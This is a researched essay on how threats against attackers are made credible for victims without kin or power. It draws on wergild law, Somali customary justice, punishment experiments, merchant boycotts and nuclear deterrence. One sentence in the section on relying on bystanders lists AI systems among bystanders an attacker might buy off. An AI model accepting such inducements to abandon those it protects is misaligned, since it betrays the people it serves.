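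A host's protection does not help a traveller whom robbers catch before he reaches a door, or one whose host is the robber. Somali custom recognises a broader duty. *Accessing Justice*, a study of Somalia's dispute resolution centres, lists the protection of women, children, the elderly and guests among the generally accepted principles of *xeer*. But a rule that clans should spare the elderly deters nobody unless some particular person must retaliate when a clan breaks it.

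### Kings and courts in place of relatives

Under the laws of Ine, who ruled the West Saxons around 690, if anyone killed a foreigner, the king took two-thirds of the wergild and the dead man's son or relatives took the rest. If there were no relatives, the king took half and the nobleman under whom the foreigner had lived took the other half. An abbot or abbess who had protected the dead man shared with the king in the same way.

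A foreign family could have been better off even though the king took two-thirds of the wergild. Suppose the wergild was 200 shillings, as for an ordinary English freeman. If a son living overseas had a one in ten chance of collecting it alone, he could expect 20 shillings on average. If the king's officers had a nine in ten chance, the son's third would bring him an average of 60. The killer's expected payment would rise from 20 shillings to 180.

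About two centuries later, King Alfred's laws provided that if someone killed a man with no relatives, half his wergild went to the king and half to his "associates". According to the notes to *Dooms of Ine*, a translation of Ine's laws, these were probably people who might have to pay for a man's wrongs during his life, and so had a claim on the money if somebody killed him. Alfred's laws support this, since the associates of a killer without relatives paid half his debt. They resembled a small dia-paying group for people who were not born into one.

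A man could gain more enforcers during his life. Under Ine's laws, the killer of a man with a 200-shilling wergild also owed 30 shillings to the man's lord, and another 30 to his godfather or godson if he had one. With all three payments, the total was 260 shillings, and three parties each had a reason to demand their share. If the victim was the king's godson, the killer owed the king a sum equal to the wergild, in addition to the wergild itself.

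These laws left some strangers unprotected. If a stranger went through the woods off the highway without shouting or blowing a horn, people could treat him as a thief and kill him. If anyone later demanded his wergild, the killer could swear that he had killed him as a thief, and neither the dead man's lord nor his associates could swear to the contrary. The killer lost this advantage only if he had hidden the killing and it came out long afterwards. Foreigners who did not know this custom were therefore in most danger off the highway, where they were unlikely to have witnesses.

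Ine also took claims away from relatives who had neglected the victim. If a man disowned his illegitimate child and someone killed the child, the payment went to the child's lord and the king instead of the father. The family of an Englishman in penal slavery lost their claim if he ran away and was killed after they had left him unransomed for a year, but the law named nobody else to receive the payment. The threat of having to pay therefore still protected the disowned child, but punishing the slave's relatives left him unprotected.

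Alfred's laws also covered people who could not speak for themselves. If someone took charge of a child or another helpless dependant and caused the dependant's death, he had to clear himself of criminal intent, but only if somebody accused him. A wronged man too weak to besiege his enemy could ride for help to the ealdorman, the king's chief officer in the district, and to the king if the ealdorman refused, but an infant could not appeal to either.

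Jewish and Islamic law provide an enforcer for victims without kin in different ways. Under a rule in the Talmud's tractate Sanhedrin, the court appoints an avenger of blood for a murdered man who has none. Biblical law forbids taking a ransom for a murderer's life, so the appointed avenger cannot expect payment and acts only because the court has told him to. In Islamic law, a saying attributed to Muhammad makes the ruler the guardian of anyone who has no guardian. The saying concerns marriage, but jurists also applied the idea to killings. Hanafi jurists held that the ruler could have the killer executed or accept blood payment, but could not pardon him without payment, because the claim was not the ruler's to give up.

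A ruler may have other reasons to be lenient. In 644, after an assassin killed the caliph Umar, Umar's son Ubayd Allah killed Hurmuzan, a Persian convert whom he suspected of taking part. In one version, preserved by the historian al-Tabari, Hurmuzan had no heir in Medina, so the new caliph, Uthman, declared himself the dead man's guardian. He chose payment over execution and paid it out of his own money, so the killing cost Ubayd Allah nothing. A ruler can afford to pursue nearly any case, including those a private enforcer would refuse as unprofitable, but he will hesitate if the killer is someone he needs.

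### Somali clans that cannot collect

In Somalia, all of these arrangements serve some people badly. The courts are short of money and buildings, and UNDP's *Nabadon Mohamud, the Somali elder delivering justice on the ground* (2025) reports that elders often handle more than 95% of disputes through customary law. The International Development Law Organization's *Inclusive Practices in Alternative Dispute Resolution* warns that this law can systematically exclude members of minority clans and make a fair result less likely for them. The exclusion is hard to escape because, according to the same paper, most people have no realistic alternative to customary law.

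Peterson and Zaki note that minority Somali communities, such as the Somali Bantu and those whom other Somalis look down on for their occupations, have adopted clan-like structures and named their own elders. But they lack the men and weapons to make anyone take those elders seriously. If a clan refuses to pay an award, the victim's clan typically threatens to kill prominent members of the other side, and a small clan cannot make that threat credibly. Its members therefore still have no effective enforcer, even though they belong to a group that was supposed to provide one.

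About half of the elders who decide these cases said that the relative power of the two clans would affect the outcome. When Peterson and Zaki asked how coming from a small clan without local influence would affect a man credibly accused of rape, 31.2% of elders said he would be more likely to be found guilty. Elders from strong clans gave this answer about as often as elders from weak ones, so it doesn't just reflect the grievances of weak clans.

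The question concerned a weak man accused of wrongdoing, while this section concerns weak victims trying to collect from someone stronger. The imbalance probably works in both directions, but nobody has data on actual outcomes that could measure it. Elders may also understate a bias in their own judgments. The sample was broad but mostly urban, and the researchers drew it from lists they had to build through their own contacts.

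A weaker clan may also receive less compensation. EUAA reports that victims from minority clans are "worth" less in blood payment than those from powerful ones. Peterson and Zaki's elders did not expect the amount to change with the strength of the accused man's clan, but this can be consistent with EUAA's report, which is about the victim's clan. An award of any size is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and over a third of the elders' recent cases were between groups that had no standing agreement on payment amounts.

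Outside the customary system, most minority Somalis cannot expect effective protection from the authorities, including the courts, according to EUAA's *Minorities* (2025). Parliamentary seats follow the "4.5 formula", under which each of the four major clan families gets an equal share and all minorities together get half of one share, or about 11% of the total. Minority members who hold office can hardly speak about what majority clans do to their people. The agency also quotes a 2024 US State Department report that faction militias and members of majority clans killed, raped and robbed minority Somalis with impunity, often with the acquiescence of officials. Clan militias persecuted minorities systematically during the civil war of the 1990s but have not done so since the early 2000s.

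*The recognition of Xeer Issa* describes victims from marginalised clans who face pressure to accept their elders' decisions, whatever they have personally lost, and says that the Islamist insurgents of al-Shabaab routinely exploit their frustration. People who can find no enforcer have an obvious reason to listen to an armed movement, whether or not it keeps its promises.

Peterson and Zaki asked the elders about replacing the separate agreements between clans with a single *xeer* that would bind everyone. Of the elders, 65.7% said they would strongly support it, including some from several dominant clans. Powerful clans have a reason to want it too, because their members may live or travel in districts where they have few relatives, much like the foreigner in Ine's laws. But a common list of payments would still not give a weak clan anyone to collect them, and Peterson and Zaki accept that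 strong clans could go on winning by having their members found innocent. A threat to go to the state courts may help more. Clans already use it to make others pay, and a victim's clan can refuse compensation and ask for the death penalty. But minorities have the least reason to expect those courts to support them.

### What a protector takes in return

The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) notes that Somali minorities often have to rely on more powerful clans for protection, but it does not record what they give in return. It lists bonded labour and land seizure among the abuses other Somalis commit against minorities. A clan powerful enough to protect a minority from these abuses could also commit them itself.

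In *Eyrbyggja saga*, the source of the story about Arnkell's sisters, two men give up property to get a chieftain's help. Arnkell's father, Thorolf, quarrelled with a freed slave named Úlfarr and sent his own slaves to burn Úlfarr in his house. Arnkell put out the fire and hanged the slaves. Úlfarr then transferred everything he owned to Arnkell, who became his protector. Thorolf wanted compensation for the slaves but could not get it from his son, so he went to another chieftain, Snorri, who took up the case only after Thorolf gave him a valuable wood. The award was twelve ounces of silver for each slave, which disgusted Thorolf.

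Thorolf later hired a man to kill Úlfarr. Arnkell's men caught and executed the killer, and Arnkell kept the farm. Arnkell had done what he promised as an enforcer, but the arrangement was awkward because he gained full use of the property once his client was dead. Úlfarr's former owners thought the property should have been theirs, and they were among the men who eventually killed Arnkell. The story suggests that its audience expected a man with only one possible protector to give up nearly all he had.

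Over generations, kings could demand more in return for enforcement. Anglo-Saxon kings began by claiming that certain offences broke the king's peace, so the offender owed damages to the king as well as the victim. In Friedman's account of how English common law developed, they kept adding offences to the list until every crime was an offence against the crown alone. A killer still faced punishment, from a state with stronger enforcers than any family could muster, but the dead man's relatives could no longer claim payment.

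## When bystanders act and when they do not

Sometimes a victim has no family or group, nobody will take over his claim, and the king has no interest in enforcing it. That leaves bystanders, who have no tie to him, owe him nothing and will get no share of a payment. If a bystander punishes the attacker and loses something by doing so, social scientists call it third-party punishment. It would be especially useful to the dead and the incapable, because they would not have to arrange it in advance. An attacker would have to worry about punishment from anyone who might learn of the attack.

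### Paying to punish in the laboratory

The best-known evidence that strangers will punish on a victim's behalf comes from Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), *Third-party punishment and social norms*. They put students into anonymous groups of three. Player A received 100 points, worth real money, and could give up to 50 of them to player B, who had none. Player C, the bystander, had 50 points and could spend them to reduce A's total by three points for each point spent. C could not gain money or a reputation by doing this, and the instructions never mentioned punishment.

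For each amount below half that A could give, about 60% of the 22 bystanders punished A. When A gave nothing, they spent an average of 14 points on punishment, which took 42 points from A.

The bystanders' punishment was not quite enough to deter anyone. On average, they took 8.4 points for every 10 that A held back, so A still gained 1.6. An A who kept everything could expect to finish with 58 points, compared with 50 for one who shared equally. A players gave away 24.5 points on average, only slightly more than people usually give when nobody can punish them.

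Fehr and Fischbacher also had bystanders watch a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each held 10 points and could keep them or give them to the other player, and the experimenter tripled any points given. Of 24 bystanders, 11 punished a player who kept his points when the other player had given his away. Keeping the points earned that player 10 extra, but the punishment took away 10 on average, so he gained nothing by keeping them. When both players had kept their points, bystanders took less than 2 from each.

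In a further experiment, people could punish either someone who had been stingy to them or someone who had been stingy to a stranger. For every 10 points held back, victims took away about 13.6, so the stingy person ended up with less than if they had shared. Bystanders took away only about 6, so being stingy was still profitable. When the victim has been murdered, only other people can punish the killer.

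Later experiments cast doubt on whether bystanders would do even this much. In Zurich, C had to decide how much to deduct for each amount A might give, before learning what A had done. This may have encouraged punishment, because people may overestimate how angry an injustice will make them. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically*, removed this feature and others that might have had the same effect. Victims still punished unfair players, but witnesses did not. The witnesses envied the unfair player's gains rather than feeling angry at his behaviour. In later work, Pedersen and others found that people punished on behalf of friends but not strangers.

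In *Punishment*, a review of laboratory and field research, Raihani and Bshary (2019) suggest another reason for caution. A bystander in these games can usually only punish or do nothing. Outside the laboratory, people can also avoid the offender, refuse to help him in future, or help the victim, and they often prefer these options to punishing. Some punishers may also just want to narrow the gap between themselves and someone richer. In the Zurich game, C could do this by giving up one point to take three from a richer player.

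The experiments show that many people will pay a little to punish a stranger when it is safe. But the participants in Zurich did not have to worry that A would retaliate after the experiment.

### What bystanders did in three societies

The Mentawai grow sago and raise pigs on the Indonesian island of Siberut. A Mentawai offender owes his victim a payment called *tulou*, which covers the damage and adds a penalty. *How justice works in a small-scale society* describes how two brothers demanded 200,000 rupiah, about $15, from the anthropologist Manvir Singh because he had missed a meeting about building a house. When Singh went to study the Mentawai, he expected communities to enforce their rules together, stepping in if someone refused to pay.

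Singh conducted 199 interviews and collected 444 cases of wrongdoing. He and his colleague Zachary Garfield found no direct third-party punishment in these cases. In four of the 302 cases they considered reliable enough to analyse, the victim or his immediate family seized property from an offender who had refused to pay. About one offence in six led to no payment.

Bystanders did help settle disputes. About half the cases for which Singh and Garfield had information involved a mediator, and about three-quarters of the unofficial mediators belonged to neither side's clan. Mediators could suggest terms and carry messages but could not force anyone to pay. One man believed that his great-uncle had stolen his pig and sold it back to him. Three unrelated men, one of them a local official, listened while he made the accusation. The great-uncle denied it and threatened to break off relations. The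 two men were the only members of their clan in the village, so the younger man dropped the matter, and none of the listeners pressed it for him.

Neighbours might still have avoided people who refused to pay, which interviews about particular cases would probably miss. Singh and Garfield also counted close relatives as part of the victim's side, so their result is not evidence against kin as enforcers. It does suggest that a Mentawai without close relatives could expect little help from others.

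The Kiowa, who hunted bison on the American Great Plains, occasionally punished on behalf of others. Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, coded 91 offences that older Kiowa had described to an ethnographer in 1935. Third parties punished the offender in six of them, or 6.6%. In two more, they made him change his behaviour by threatening to punish him. They tried to mediate or stop a fight in 37.4% of cases. Often a religious leader offered the two sides a peace pipe without settling who had been in the right, and anyone who smoked it swore to take no further revenge.

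Among the Kiowa, third parties punished or threatened the offender in seven of the 22 offences that endangered the whole tribe, such as murder, treason or disturbing the peace. They did so in only one of the 69 private disputes, which were mostly about adultery, stolen wives and property. In four of these eight cases, those who acted were band leaders or members of military societies, whose job included keeping order. A Kiowa could therefore hope for some help from third parties if an attack on him seemed to threaten the whole tribe. The cases are old memories, though, and eight is a small sample.

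Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, bystanders often pay part of the offender's debt. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) examines 333 village court cases about marriage, property, land and assault. Between 30 and more than 200 people attend a hearing. They give evidence, argue about the settlement and sometimes contribute cash to help end the dispute. At one hearing, a woman wanted to divorce her husband because he drank and neglected his family. A leader in the crowd, who like the husband had lost his father young, paid her 160 kina to give him another chance.

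Wiessner followed up 42 settlements. In 27 of them the victim received more than the court had ordered, and 39% of the main contributors were distant relatives or not relatives at all. These contributions are good for victims but may weaken deterrence. If a man owes 1,000 kina and his neighbours pay 600, he loses only 400. But neighbours stop helping people who offend repeatedly, which may restrain him. In three of the 42 cases nobody contributed, because the offender was stingy, uncooperative or had offended before. The village courts do not try murders, so we cannot infer from these figures what bystanders would do for a murder victim.

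### Whom third parties defend

A much larger study seems at first to contradict all this. In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (2026), Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues coded 3,961 ethnographic passages on 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. They found good evidence of third-party punishment in about 94% of the societies and of punishment by victims in about 67%.

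In about 93% of the societies with third-party punishment, people punished on behalf of the community or its rules, and in 39% they punished on behalf of relatives. In fewer than 9% they punished on behalf of friends or allies, although this may partly be because ethnographers do not always identify friendships. Punishment for relatives was more common where kinship organised more of social life, and appeared especially in ethnographic passages about killings. Punishment for the community was more common where a society had specialised roles and political offices.

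The disagreement with the Mentawai study is smaller than it looks. Garfield and his co-authors counted any penalty that someone other than the victim imposed on an offender, including a chief's fine, a police beating, or ridicule by the whole camp. In early results from a follow-up, 38% of the passages about punishment on behalf of the community described formal institutions and 27% described informal action, while the rest were unclear or mixed. Informal punishment was usually collective too. The Copper Inuit of the Arctic, for instance, chose an avenger after a killing. Garfield and colleagues conclude that most of this punishment had the community's approval, and that individuals seldom began it on their own.

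Their method probably exaggerates how much third parties do compared with victims. Their database search included headings such as "execution of justice" and "offenses against the state", and ethnographers are more likely to hear about a public execution than a private quarrel. But the study makes it hard to argue that only modern states punish on behalf of people outside the family. A victim without relatives can reasonably hope for help if his community regards the attack as an offence against itself and has some way of deciding who should respond. He has much less reason to hope that a passer-by will take up his case alone. In *Aiding Peace, Abetting Violence* (2005), a study of violent criminals, Phillips and Cooney likewise found that people took part in violence for friends, relatives and fellow gang members but hardly ever for strangers.

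### "I could be next"

One reason for a bystander to intervene when someone else is attacked is that the attacker may come for him later. In *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, Krasnow and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation against the more popular one, that people punish to keep their group cooperative. They found that people who did not know how an offender would treat them guessed from how he had treated somebody else. The worse they expected him to treat them, the more they punished. When they could see how he treated them, they relied on that instead.

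More recent experiments with students in China support the same conclusion. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, asked each student to imagine that someone had split 100 yuan unfairly with another person. The student could spend up to 50 yuan to punish the divider. Students were more lenient towards friends than strangers, but they punished friends more for cheating another of their own friends. Someone who cheats one friend might cheat another, and students did feel more threatened when the offender had the same relationship to them as to the victim. This feeling statistically explained part of the extra punishment. However, the offences were imaginary, and some students may have punished friends more because betraying a friend seemed worse.

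If bystanders act because an attack makes them fear for their own safety, they will help some victims much more readily than others. A bystander has reason to worry when an attacker robs somebody like himself. But if the attacker picks a frail old man because he is frail, a strong neighbour learns little about his own danger. Attacks on people who cannot defend themselves will therefore often worry bystanders less, even though these victims most need their help.

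Bystanders who are afraid may still do nothing, because each would rather let someone else take the risk. Two models from economics and political science show how bystanders can overcome this problem and how an attacker can prevent them from doing so.

### A boycott on behalf of one merchant

Medieval merchants who traded abroad depended on foreign rulers to protect their goods. A ruler wanted their taxes but could also rob them, or let his subjects do so. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) uses a model to explain why merchants needed guilds to deter this. The numbers below are invented, but the reasoning follows the paper's.

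Suppose up to 100 merchants could trade profitably in a town. The first to arrive brings the ruler about 20 ounces of silver a year in taxes. Each additional merchant brings a little less, because the others already sell most of what the town wants, and the hundredth brings almost nothing. The ruler can rob any merchant of 30 ounces, and he cares about his taxes over the next five years.

1. *Each merchant acts alone.* A merchant who is robbed never returns, but the others keep coming. With 100 merchants in town, the ruler gains 30 ounces from a robbery and loses almost no tax, because the other 99 sell nearly as much as before. He will rob somebody. It does not matter which merchant he chooses, since any one of them is easy to replace.

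2. *Merchants stay away if they do not feel safe.* If only about 70 come, each one adds about 6 ounces a year, or 30 over five years. Robbing him no longer pays. The merchants who do come are safe, but the town loses the trade of the other 30.

3. *The merchants agree to a boycott.* If the ruler robs even one of them, all will leave, which would cost him nearly 5,000 ounces of tax over five years. He could get only 3,000 by robbing all 100, so this threat would protect everyone. But once the town is empty, a single merchant who returns can sell at high prices and brings the ruler 20 ounces a year. The ruler now has good reason to treat him well, and the merchant knows it. He goes back, and up to about 70 can follow him safely.

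4. *The ruler expects the boycott to leak.* If 70 merchants will return, he stands to lose only about 435 ounces over five years. That would still stop him from robbing one merchant, but he could profit by robbing 15 at once.

5. *The guild punishes merchants who break the boycott.* If a merchant would lose more by expulsion than he could earn in the empty town, he stays away. The ruler then faces the full loss again, and all 100 merchants can trade.

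A merchant may trade too little for the ruler to miss his business, but he is safe because the ruler would lose everyone's trade by robbing him. The other merchants don't need to care about him, since each would stay away to keep his own place in the guild.

Greif, Milgrom and Weingast found a case of this in the quarrel between Bruges and the Hansa, a league of mostly German trading towns. In 1358 the Hansa declared an embargo against Bruges and threatened to expel permanently any town or merchant who disobeyed. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering privileges to other towns. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

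The historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), doubts that guilds existed to protect merchants, and puts more weight on the guilds' efforts to shut out competitors. Guilds may well have done both. A merchant fears expulsion only if membership is valuable, and a monopoly makes it valuable. But a guild's boycotts would not have protected the outsiders it kept out of a market.

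### Robbing one group and paying another

The ruler in the guild model tries to win back merchants after a robbery. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast considered a ruler who tries to win over one group of subjects beforehand, by offering it a share of what he steals from another.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B. In a normal year each keeps 80 ounces and the ruler collects 20. He can take another 30 from A, keep 20 of it and give 10 to B. Resisting costs a group 10 ounces. If both resist, the robbery fails and the ruler loses his throne, but neither group can stop him alone. These numbers are also invented.

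| What happens that year | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler robs nobody | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| He tries to rob A, and both groups resist | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| He robs A, A resists alone, and B takes the bribe | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| He robs A, A gives in, and B takes the bribe | 40 | 50 | 90 |

In the bribed outcome, shown in the last row, B gets 90 ounces and would only lose by resisting. A cannot win without B, so resisting would reduce its 50 ounces to 40. The ruler gets 40 instead of the 20 he would have if he behaved. Nobody can do better by changing course alone, and the same thing can happen every year.

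Solidarity can also be stable if B thinks about later years. Suppose both groups expect that if B abandons A now, then from next year on A will take the ruler's bribes while he robs B. Abandoning A would give B 90 ounces this year but only 50 a year afterwards. If B helps A, it gets 70 this year and 80 a year afterwards under a new ruler. B gives up 20 ounces now to avoid losing 30 every year after, so it resists unless it cares very little about the future. A resists as well, because with B's help it gets 70 instead of 50. The ruler can foresee this and prefers 20 ounces to nothing, so he robs nobody and neither group has to fight.

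The same people with the same payoffs can therefore end up in either situation, depending on what they expect of each other. B does better when the ruler bribes it every year than when he robs nobody. It defends A only because it expects to be robbed otherwise. If the ruler can convince B that he will never rob it, he can rob A by paying B a 10-ounce bribe.

Weingast applied the model to seventeenth-century England. Charles II acted against the Whigs, one of the two main parties, with the support of the other, the Tories. His successor James II then attacked Tory interests as well. The two parties joined to remove him in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights that followed set out things a king must not do. Before then the parties had disagreed about which royal acts were abuses. Without some agreement about what counts as an abuse, the ruler may not need to bribe anyone, because B may think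 A is only paying what it owes.

### What to check before relying on bystanders

The first question is what a bystander would lose if the attacker went unpunished. General disapproval is weak evidence of a stake, since the students in Zurich disapproved of selfish players and still left them with a profit. A better test is whether the attacker could do the same to the bystander and would want to. If he could not, somebody has to give the bystander another reason to act. The Hansa threatened expulsion, and some volunteers act for status.

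Bystanders also need to agree on what counts as a wrong and whether it happened. The men who listened to the Mentawai quarrel could not know whose pig the great-uncle had sold. A published list of forbidden acts helps bystanders agree on what counts as a wrong, but it does little about acts committed in secret. The list works best if it names acts that everyone can recognise, such as seizing a merchant's goods, and sets out in advance how each bystander must respond. Under a rule against "unfair treatment", bystanders are more likely to wait and see what others think.

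It also helps to work out what it would cost the attacker to buy off the bystanders, whether they are merchants, clans or AI systems. In the example above, the ruler takes only 30 ounces from A, so he cannot compensate B for losing 30 ounces every year. But he can try to persuade B that it will never suffer that loss. His promise is easiest to believe if he can point to a lasting difference between the two groups, such as religion, and say that he robs only people on A's side of it.

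## Making sure the threat is carried out after the victim is dead

An enforcer who has promised to avenge a victim may be better off not retaliating once the victim is dead. To ensure that he retaliates anyway, something has to bind him beforehand.

### Anger and the fear of contempt

Some animals bind themselves like this without any planning. Friedman describes how a bird or fish that has marked out a territory fights more desperately the farther a trespasser comes into it. Both animals would lose by fighting to the death, so the trespasser usually retreats unless it is much stronger. Friedman regards vengefulness as the human equivalent.

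In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank imagines that Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith wants to steal. Jones could go to court to get it back, but he would lose $300 in earnings that day. Smith will steal the briefcase if he thinks Jones will decide on money alone. He will leave it alone if he knows Jones would be too angry to care about the $300, and Jones will never have to go to court. Other people must be able to recognise such a temper, and it must be hard to fake, or calm people would pretend to have one. Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, had argued in 1987 that the emotion must also respond to what the other person does, because a man who is angry with everybody gives nobody a reason to behave well.

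*‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, an article on the psychology of revenge and deterrence, adds that people take revenge because they expect to enjoy it, and seldom because they expect it to deter anyone. That makes the threat more believable, since the avenger gets his reward even if the revenge achieves nothing else. Pretending to have such a motive is harder. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, including use nuclear weapons, but this does not seem to have worked.

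Jones's temper would not protect him from a murderer, because it would die with him. His brother might be angry enough to avenge him, but a second cousin probably would not be. Honour can lead relatives who feel no anger to take revenge. *Revenge and Victim Justice* (Barton, 1996) quotes Herbert Spencer, who surveyed revenge in many preindustrial societies and concluded that these societies treated it as a moral obligation.

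Suppose the robber kills the farmer who threatened to burn his barns, and the farmer's cousin inherits the threat. Burning the barns would cost the cousin 60 ounces of silver and gain him nothing, so he would stay at home. But if his neighbours would despise him for staying, and he would pay 80 ounces to avoid that, he would burn the barns.

However, honour depends on neighbours who know that the cousin owes revenge and are alive to despise him if he fails to take it. If the attacker destroys the whole district, nobody will be left to despise a survivor who slips away.

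### Retaliating for a country that no longer exists

A nuclear first strike could put a whole country in the dead victim's position. Sheltering its missiles preserves its ability to retaliate, but someone still has to decide to launch them when there may be nothing left to save. Schelling thought a state made its threat more credible by limiting its own freedom to back down. He particularly emphasized what he called "automaticity", which removes deliberation from the decision to retaliate.

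Herman Kahn, a physicist and nuclear strategist, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device buried deep underground and connected to sensors across the United States. If a computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions there, the device would destroy all human life. Nobody built this "Doomsday Machine". Kahn thought it would be more frightening than existing weapons and more certain to go off, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), such a device fails to deter an attack because the Soviet leaders switch it on before telling anyone about it.

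The closest real system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and engineers. In their accounts, the leadership could activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the General Staff failed, launch authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered a fully automatic version but kept the officers, so the popular picture of a machine that fires by itself is probably wrong, at least for the original system.

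The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, apparently repeating the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*, where the doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Perimeter may have had a second purpose that did not depend on the enemy knowing about it. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch his missiles on an uncertain warning. In 2011 the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, and in 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "dead hand" during a public quarrel with Donald Trump. Outsiders do not know how much of the system Russia has since automated.

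The officers in the bunker fit a wider pattern that Reiter (2025) describes in *Untied Hands*. He argues, against Schelling, that states prefer not to tie their hands because they want to be able to avoid a costly or catastrophic war. He thinks this helps explain why crises almost never escalate into wars that nobody intended. If he is right, real commitments will usually be less binding than the theory recommends, and attackers may know it.

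### Weighing the device against a mistake

Suppose that a country would have a 30% chance of retaliating after a first strike, and that an automatic device would raise this to 90%. If the attacker would lose 100 units from retaliation, the device raises his expected loss from 30 to 90. It therefore changes the decision only of attackers who would gain between 30 and 90 by striking. An attacker who would gain 20 would be deterred without the device, and one who would gain 95 would strike despite it.

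The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose each year brings a 1% chance of a crisis in which the rival stands to gain 50. A first strike by the rival would kill 50 million people, and retaliation would kill 50 million of the rival's people. If the device fires by mistake, it kills 50 million of the rival's people, and the rival fires back and kills another 50 million.

| | No device | Device with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mistake | Device with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a mistake |
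|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a first strike | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average deaths per year | 650,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

Without the device, a first strike kills 50 million people, and there is a 30% chance that another 50 million die, for an average of 65 million deaths per attack. With a 1% chance of attack each year, that averages 650,000 deaths a year. The device breaks even when its yearly chance of a mistake is 0.65%, so with these death tolls it saves lives only if a mistake is less than about two-thirds as likely as the attack it would prevent.

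A government that counts only its own dead will accept more risk. Without the device, it expects to lose 500,000 people a year on average, so it would tolerate up to a 1% chance of a mistake. At 0.8%, the policy would protect the government's own people but kill more people overall.

A small yearly chance of firing by mistake also adds up. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance over fifty years is about 5%, and if it is 1 in 100, about 40%. Switching the device on only during crises, as in the Soviet arrangement, would leave less time for mistakes. If crises filled one month of each year, and mistakes were equally likely at any time, the risk would fall to a twelfth. But people who already expect an attack are more likely to take a false alarm for a real one, so the risk would fall by less than that.

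The chance of the attack is the hardest number to estimate. If it is one in 10,000 a year instead of one in 100, both devices in the table cause far more deaths than they prevent.

### Forming an intention it would be wrong to carry out

Britain has its prime minister decide in advance whether to retaliate. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one to the commander of each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Britain has kept at least one such submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. The letters contain instructions for use if an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in their place. The options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

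James Callaghan, who was prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said that he would have ordered retaliation if it had become necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Because the letters are secret, a prime minister could order the submarines to hold fire while telling the world the opposite. An attacker who believed him would be deterred without anyone having to intend a massacre.

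Some defenders cannot bluff, perhaps because they lie badly or because spies would find out. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked what such a defender should do in a case with four features:

1. He can probably prevent a terrible injustice only by really intending to retaliate in a way that would harm innocent people.
2. The intention would very probably work.
3. The harm on each side would be enormous, and the retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less.
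4. If the attack came anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka concludes that the defender ought to intend to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. We normally think it wrong to intend a wrongful act because most intentions matter only for the acts they lead to. But the intention to retaliate may itself prevent the attack, and if it does, the defender never retaliates.

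But a good and rational defender seems unable to form the intention to retaliate. He knows that after an attack he will have conclusive reasons not to, and he cannot sincerely plan to ignore them. He could hand the decision to vengeful people or to a machine. If he has neither, Kavka says, he may have to turn himself into someone who would retaliate, for instance through re-education. It could then be right for a good man to corrupt himself deliberately.

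Another of Kavka's puzzles raises the same problem about intention without the moral question. A rich man will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. By morning you will have no reason to drink it, and if you foresee this at midnight, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

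David Gauthier, a philosopher of rational choice, argued in 1984 that if it is rational to form an intention, it is also rational to carry it out. The farmer's threat shows why this view is attractive. Suppose he will certainly lose 40 ounces to a robber if he makes no threat, while a sincere threat to burn the robber's barns will work nine times out of ten. If the threat fails, he loses the 40 and spends another 60 burning the barns. His average loss is 10 ounces with the threat and 40 without it. On Gauthier's early view, because making the threat was the best plan, burning the barns after a robbery is rational too. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) makes a similar argument about morality, that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

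Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, withdrew this defence of deterrence. After a robbery, the farmer knows his threat has failed. If he now burns the barns, he will have lost 100 ounces in all, compared with 40 if he had never made a threat. Gauthier concluded that it cannot be rational to continue with a plan that has left you worse off than having no plan. Since the farmer could foresee this, he cannot make the threat sincerely either.

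Gauthier made an exception for policies. Suppose that without a policy of threatening every robber, the farmer would be robbed every year for ten years and lose 400 ounces. With the policy, he is robbed once, burns one set of barns and loses 100 ounces. Burning the barns is rational because the policy as a whole still leaves him better off. But Gauthier ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring such disaster on the person carrying them out that no earlier benefit could make up for it.

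A destroyed country does not quite fit this account because it has little left to lose, so carrying out its threat may do it almost no further harm. The strongest reason not to retaliate is that millions of people in the other country would die, which is Kavka's moral problem.

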